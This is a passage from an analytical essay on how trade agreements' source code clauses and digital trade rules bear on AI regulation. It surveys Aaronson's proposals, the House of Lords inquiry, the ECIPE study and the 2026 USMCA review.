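The Commission also withheld some of its trade department's papers on the AI Act when a non-governmental organisation asked for them, to protect its position in digital trade negotiations. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access* (2024), the Commission released more after the Act had passed and some of the negotiations had ended. The Ombudsman did not examine whether trade policy had weakened the Act, but the case illustrates Aaronson's complaint that secret negotiations make public trust harder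 to build.

EDRi (2025), a European network of digital rights groups, still lists source code bans among the barriers to software oversight, despite their exceptions for public authorities. Yet the Commission has since drafted enforcement rules that would let it inspect the source code, weights and hosting infrastructure of general-purpose models, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. This is only weak evidence that the clauses are harmless, because each clause protects only companies from the partner country. The EU agreements that Irion discusses are with Japan, Mexico and the United Kingdom, while many of the leading models are American.

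### The House of Lords inquiry

In 2024 a committee of the British Parliament heard from both sides. Sabina Ciofu of the industry association techUK warned against "asking for intellectual property in exchange for market access". Jones, Irion and their co-authors replied that the clauses took too little account of the rules Britain might need for AI. They also complained that only industry had been able to comment regularly on digital trade provisions, through an advisory group that no longer exists.

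The trade minister, Douglas Alexander, told the committee that Britain's source code articles contained "targeted exceptions" and left space for future regulation. His description fits the agreement with Ukraine better than the CPTPP, which Britain has also joined.

The House of Lords International Agreements Committee's *Data and Digital Trade* (2024) called the evidence "mixed" and recommended a comprehensive review of source code provisions, especially their exceptions. Its source code chapter mentions no British audit that a clause had blocked. The witnesses disagreed mostly about laws that Britain had not yet written.

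### No ruling from a trade tribunal

No government is known to have brought a trade dispute over a source code clause, so these legal readings remain predictions. Defenders of the clauses can cite this as a sign that they do not hinder regulation, though critics can answer that governments weaken their laws in advance, as the Commission did in 2021. The WTO is unlikely to settle the matter soon, because the electronic commerce text that negotiators agreed on in July 2024 has no provisions on source code.

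The nearest thing to a ruling comes from New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown. It examined the CPTPP's electronic commerce rules, including the source code clause, after Māori raised concerns about biased assumptions in algorithms and training data. The tribunal found that the rules posed significant risks to Māori interests and that the exceptions did not protect them well enough. It was applying the Crown's duties to Māori under the Treaty of Waitangi, so its finding does not settle what code a CPTPP government may demand for an audit. New Zealand left a source code clause out of its trade agreement with the United Kingdom, although its agreement with the European Union has one.

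## What Aaronson would have trade agreements do for AI governance

Aaronson's proposals leave source code clauses unchanged, while Irion, Jones and other critics want to narrow or drop them. She wants trade agreements to deal with online harms that worry ordinary users, and she wants governments to listen to more people when they negotiate. Her proposals from 2021 to 2023 concern data and disinformation. Her later ones, on public consultation and the work of the WTO, deal with AI directly. She has also long supported a Congressional Trade Office, which would cover all of trade policy.

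### Rules for ransomware, disinformation and shutdowns

In 2019 Japanese Prime Minister Shinzo Abe called for "data free flow with trust" but never explained what rules would produce it. Aaronson took up the question in *Listening to Users and Other Ideas for Building Trust in Digital Trade* (2021), parts of which she reused in her 2023 article for the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy*. She argued that negotiators should start from the problems that make people distrust the internet. Only four of the seven agreements she compared mention trust, and none explains how to build it.

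Aaronson models her proposal on how trade agreements treat spam. Six of the seven require each government to enforce its own anti-spam law, and RCEP requires its members to adopt or maintain one, so governments can cooperate against spam without agreeing on a single law. Aaronson argues that disinformation and ransomware (software that locks or steals data until the victim pays) resemble spam because they are also malicious data flows that cross borders, often with the help of bots. No country can stop them alone, and she fears that if each government acts separately, some will attract companies by keeping their rules lax.

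Aaronson does not draft a ransomware article, but one modelled on the spam rules would presumably require each government to outlaw attacks and pursue attackers on its territory. Other governments could then bring a dispute against a country that sheltered the attackers.

The analogy is weaker for disinformation because somebody has to decide what is false, whereas a spam law can apply to any unsolicited commercial message, true or false. Aaronson acknowledges that countries disagree about which speech to restrict, and that trade diplomats are reluctant to get involved. She also warns that the remedies can themselves distort trade. For example, a ban on bots that send disinformation across borders might violate national treatment, the rule that governments must treat foreign products no worse than domestic ones.

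Internet shutdowns are a different problem because governments cause them. Aaronson cites an estimate that shutdowns cost the world $5.45 billion in 2021 and affected about 486 million people, though she considers such figures inexact. When she wrote, no government had challenged a shutdown or an act of censorship in a trade dispute. She thinks a case could clarify when the exceptions in trade agreements allow shutdowns or censorship, for instance by settling whether China's "Great Firewall" is a trade barrier. Such a ruling could also help governments that want to regulate AI, since they might have to defend their laws under the same exceptions.

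### Who gets a say

Aaronson thinks negotiators have neglected these harms because they pay more attention to technology companies than to users. Most democracies already ask for public comments on trade. The United States did so on foreign digital taxes, Canada on joining DEPA, and Australia on its future digital trade rules. But she found no evidence that any of them had used the comments in an agreement or a policy.

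She wants governments to invite comments regularly through an online portal and to report each year who commented and what officials did with the comments. The reports would give officials a reason to read the comments and the public more reason to send them. She also suggests crowdsourcing opinions on subjects that agreements do not yet cover, such as whether banning an app is censorship. Finally, she asks officials to be more open about the aims and progress of negotiations on data.

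*Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025) examines how the American government consulted the public about AI. In 2023 President Biden ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, to seek views on powerful AI models whose weights are widely available. The agency asked 52 questions. About 300 people and organisations responded, and most answered only one or two. Those who gave their names mostly had a direct stake, such as engineers and artists, and very few were consumers. According to Aaronson, NTIA's final report gave no details of the responses.

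A duty to report on comments would correct the last of these faults, but it would not broaden the range of people who comment. Most people who commented to NTIA seemed to favour open-source AI, but in a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people that Aaronson cites, only 23 per cent supported making powerful models open source and 47 per cent opposed it. If NTIA had followed the comments, it might have moved further from public opinion. Aaronson recognises that comments are rarely representative, and she recommends alternatives such as citizen science, in which members of the public help carry out research.

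Aaronson's other proposal on participation is a Congressional Trade Office, which would give Congress independent, nonpartisan advice and help it monitor negotiations and enforcement. She backed the idea, which came from Senator Max Baucus, in *A Different Structure for Making Trade Policy* (2012). She has since returned to it in an article about President Trump's tariffs, arguing that Congress lacks the expertise to set trade objectives and check what the administration does. The office would not be specifically for AI, but its staff could, for example, warn members that a source code clause under negotiation might conflict with an AI bill they were considering.

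### What she asks of the WTO

Aaronson makes her most direct proposals on AI and trade in a December 2025 paper about the WTO's study of the subject. The WTO had asked how it could help spread the benefits of AI widely and coordinate the response to AI's challenges. She recommended that the WTO research global issues related to trade, use its trade policy reviews to understand data markets, and work with civil society groups that have expertise in competition policy and data governance.

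The most concrete of these suggestions concerns trade policy reviews, in which WTO members question one government about its trade policies, using a report from that government and another from the WTO's staff. The staff's report could include a section on which data the country's firms buy and sell, and what rules apply. Aaronson's Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub argues that people have little information about what data firms collect or how they use and sell it.

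This would probably not require a new treaty, so it would be easier to carry out than most trade reforms. However, a review examines governments and cannot compel a company to disclose its training data or explain its model. It could show regulators what information they lack about data markets, but they would still need their own laws to obtain it.

### Trade agreements or a standard-setting body?

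Aaronson is ambivalent about trade agreements but values them because they are binding and usually subject to dispute settlement. She contrasts them with a report on responsible behaviour in cyberspace, which a United Nations working group of all 193 members endorsed in March 2021. She found the report vague about what governments should do.

Even so, she calls the trade regime "not the only or best venue" for combining free data flows with trust. Patrick Leblond of the University of Ottawa goes further in a chapter of *Addressing Impediments to Digital Trade*, edited by Borchert and Winters (2021). He wants cross-border data flows to be governed "beyond trade agreements" and draws inspiration from the bodies that set international financial standards.

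The best known of those bodies is the Basel Committee, in which central banks and bank supervisors agree on minimum rules, such as how much capital a bank must hold. The rules have no legal force in a country until it writes them into law, and the committee can revise them without reopening a treaty. A similar body for data would give more of the work to regulators, who know the subject better than trade negotiators do.

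Common standards could also ease a problem that Borchert and Winters describe in their introduction. A government that signs a binding agreement before settling its own digital policy may accept rules that do not suit its citizens. But if all governments settle their policies at home first, they will find it hard to agree on anything. Common standards would let them cooperate while they are still working out what they want, as many still are with AI.

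Enforcement would be weaker under this model, since a government could not bring a trade dispute against another for ignoring a standard. The model also might not satisfy Aaronson's demand for public participation, because central bankers and supervisors are not obviously closer to the public than trade negotiators are.

Leblond's chapter concerns data flows, but the same approach could help with AI audits. Irion sees the lack of agreed AI standards as one reason why relying on the general exceptions is risky, so a new standard might make an audit law easier to defend. If regulators from many countries agreed on when an audit needs source code, a government could cite that agreement to show that its demand for the code was necessary. The standard would not, however, cancel a source code clause that the government had already signed.

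### Do non-binding AI provisions change anything?

DEPA's AI article commits governments only to try to promote ethical frameworks, and there is little evidence on whether such provisions lead governments to hold AI developers to account. The best evidence on non-binding provisions is about trade.

In *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, a 2025 study for the Brussels think tank ECIPE, Sisto and van der Marel examined preferential trade agreements (PTAs), which give members better terms than other countries get. They identified 537 AI-related provisions in 137 agreements using TAPED, a database of digital trade provisions. About 60 per cent of the provisions were binding. They scored the depth of the binding and non-binding provisions separately, based on the number of each.

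To see where the provisions mattered, they ranked industries by the share of European firms that used at least one of seven AI technologies in 2021. They put these figures into a gravity model, the standard tool for estimating how agreements affect trade between pairs of countries. The model controlled for yearly changes in each exporting and importing country, and for each pair's lasting features and trend over time.

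Deeper binding provisions were associated with about 13 per cent more trade in AI-intensive sectors, and deeper non-binding provisions with about 12 per cent more. Binding provisions had the most effect on customs duties and data protection. Non-binding provisions were especially effective on cross-border data flows and on newer subjects such as technical standards and interoperability. Sisto and van der Marel suggest that AI requires regulators to cooperate in ways that are hard to enforce by law. This fits Sävenborg's view that dialogue between governments is useful even when it creates no firm obligation.

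However, the study measures trade, so it cannot show whether AI became more accountable. Its definition of "AI-related" is also very broad, covering customs duties on electronic transmissions as well as protection for source code and algorithms. A source code clause that made audits harder would therefore raise an agreement's score. Industries that use a lot of AI probably also use a lot of other digital technology, so some of the extra trade may have little to do with AI.

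For Aaronson's purposes, a better study would compare what governments required of AI developers before and after joining an agreement like DEPA. The ECIPE result is still encouraging for what she recommends to the WTO, which also relies on cooperation, but it does not show that the recommendations would work.

### The agreements in late 2026

The USMCA's scheduled review in 2026 was the most obvious chance to change a source code clause. The three governments could have extended the agreement for another 16 years, as Canada recommended. On 1 July the United States refused to extend it in its current form. American officials cited the deal's "shortcomings" (Van Dyk, *U.S. rejects CUSMA renewal, triggers annual review process, cites deal’s ‘shortcomings’*, 2026). Digital Journal expected the decision to increase uncertainty for businesses (*US refuses to extend North America trade pact in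 current form*, 2026). The agreement remains in force until 2036, but the governments must now review it every year.

Most of the conflict since then has been over other matters. Canada suspended its talks with the United States in August, saying it would not compromise on protecting the French language and Canadian culture. Mendoza (2026) reported in *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* that by November the United States was charging a 50 per cent tariff on about $20 billion of Canadian goods. American and Mexican officials had held three rounds of talks by October, and Mexico's economy secretary expected a fourth before the end of the year.

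The digital trade chapter has not changed. As of 18 October, ICPA had found no published proposal on AI source code, model weights or access to training data, though it noted a public controversy in July over whether Article 19.16 conflicts with AI rules on incident reports, safety documents and transparency. That month Canada opened a consultation on labelling AI-generated content, tracking serious incidents and monitoring AI agents. A government could do most of this without seeing any source code, so Article 19.16 should be only a minor obstacle.

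Technology companies want the chapter to give them more protection. According to Public Citizen's *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review*, the Computer and Communications Industry Association asked for a rule against governments requesting information on model weights as a condition of market access. It is unclear whether Article 19.16 covers weights, and this rule would settle the question in the companies' favour. Its effect on audits would depend on whether the exception for regulators also applied to it. Other industry groups asked for voluntary, industry-led standards and explicit protection for training AI on copyrighted material.

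Public Citizen objects that auditors may need model weights to find security flaws, test for discrimination and check what developers claim about safety. It opposes expanding the chapter and criticises the rules already in it. Aaronson shares its concern about access to information but supports the free flow of data, which Public Citizen fears could threaten state privacy laws in Montana and California.

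ITIF would replace the chapter with one on the "digital economy and security", which would cover AI and could align the three countries' export controls. It also wants to limit the exemption for government procurement, which lets public agencies demand code in their contracts. But ITIF's complaint is about rules that make suppliers store data locally, and a narrower exemption could address those rules without changing agencies' access to code.

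In March 2026, 67 WTO members adopted an interim route to an electronic commerce agreement. ITIF considers the agreement much weaker than the USMCA chapter because it neither bans data localisation nor guarantees free data flows. The text negotiators settled in 2024 also has no provisions on source code. A government can therefore join without limiting its power to demand code, but it remains bound by any source code clause in its other agreements. For the same reason, the agreement does not clarify what an AI regulator may ask for.

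### Whether governments have taken up her ideas

None of Aaronson's proposals has clearly become policy. In 2023 she found that no trade agreement governed disinformation, ransomware or censorship, and the unchanged USMCA chapter still has no rules specifically for them. The WTO thanked her, among other outside experts, for comments on an early draft of its World Trade Report 2025. That shows its staff listened to her, but there is no sign yet that trade policy reviews examine data markets.

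American trade officials have opened a consultation for the 2027 review of the USMCA, with written comments due by 12 January and a public hearing to follow. Aaronson considers such consultations incomplete unless officials later show how they used the comments. Elsewhere the administration has moved away from the openness she wants. Public Citizen complains that it negotiated its recent Agreements on Reciprocal Trade in complete secrecy, without publishing drafts or involving the public.

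Her idea of a Congressional Trade Office has come closest to being adopted. In July 2026 Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill to take away what he called the president's "unfettered tariff power" in his opening statement (Wyden 2026). The Senate Finance Committee's *One pager on Congressional Trade Powers Reform Act* describes a new Joint Committee on Tariffs and Trade with a nonpartisan staff of economists, lawyers and other trade specialists. CSIS's *The People Are Restless* adds that the committee would have ten members, split equally between the House and Senate, and 30 days to assess each tariff proposal.

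The bill would give Congress some of the expertise that Aaronson has wanted since 2012, though nothing indicates that Wyden got the idea from her. Its committee would mainly judge tariffs, whereas her office would advise members on every trade issue and monitor negotiations. Only her office would be likely to examine a source code clause before the United States agreed to it.
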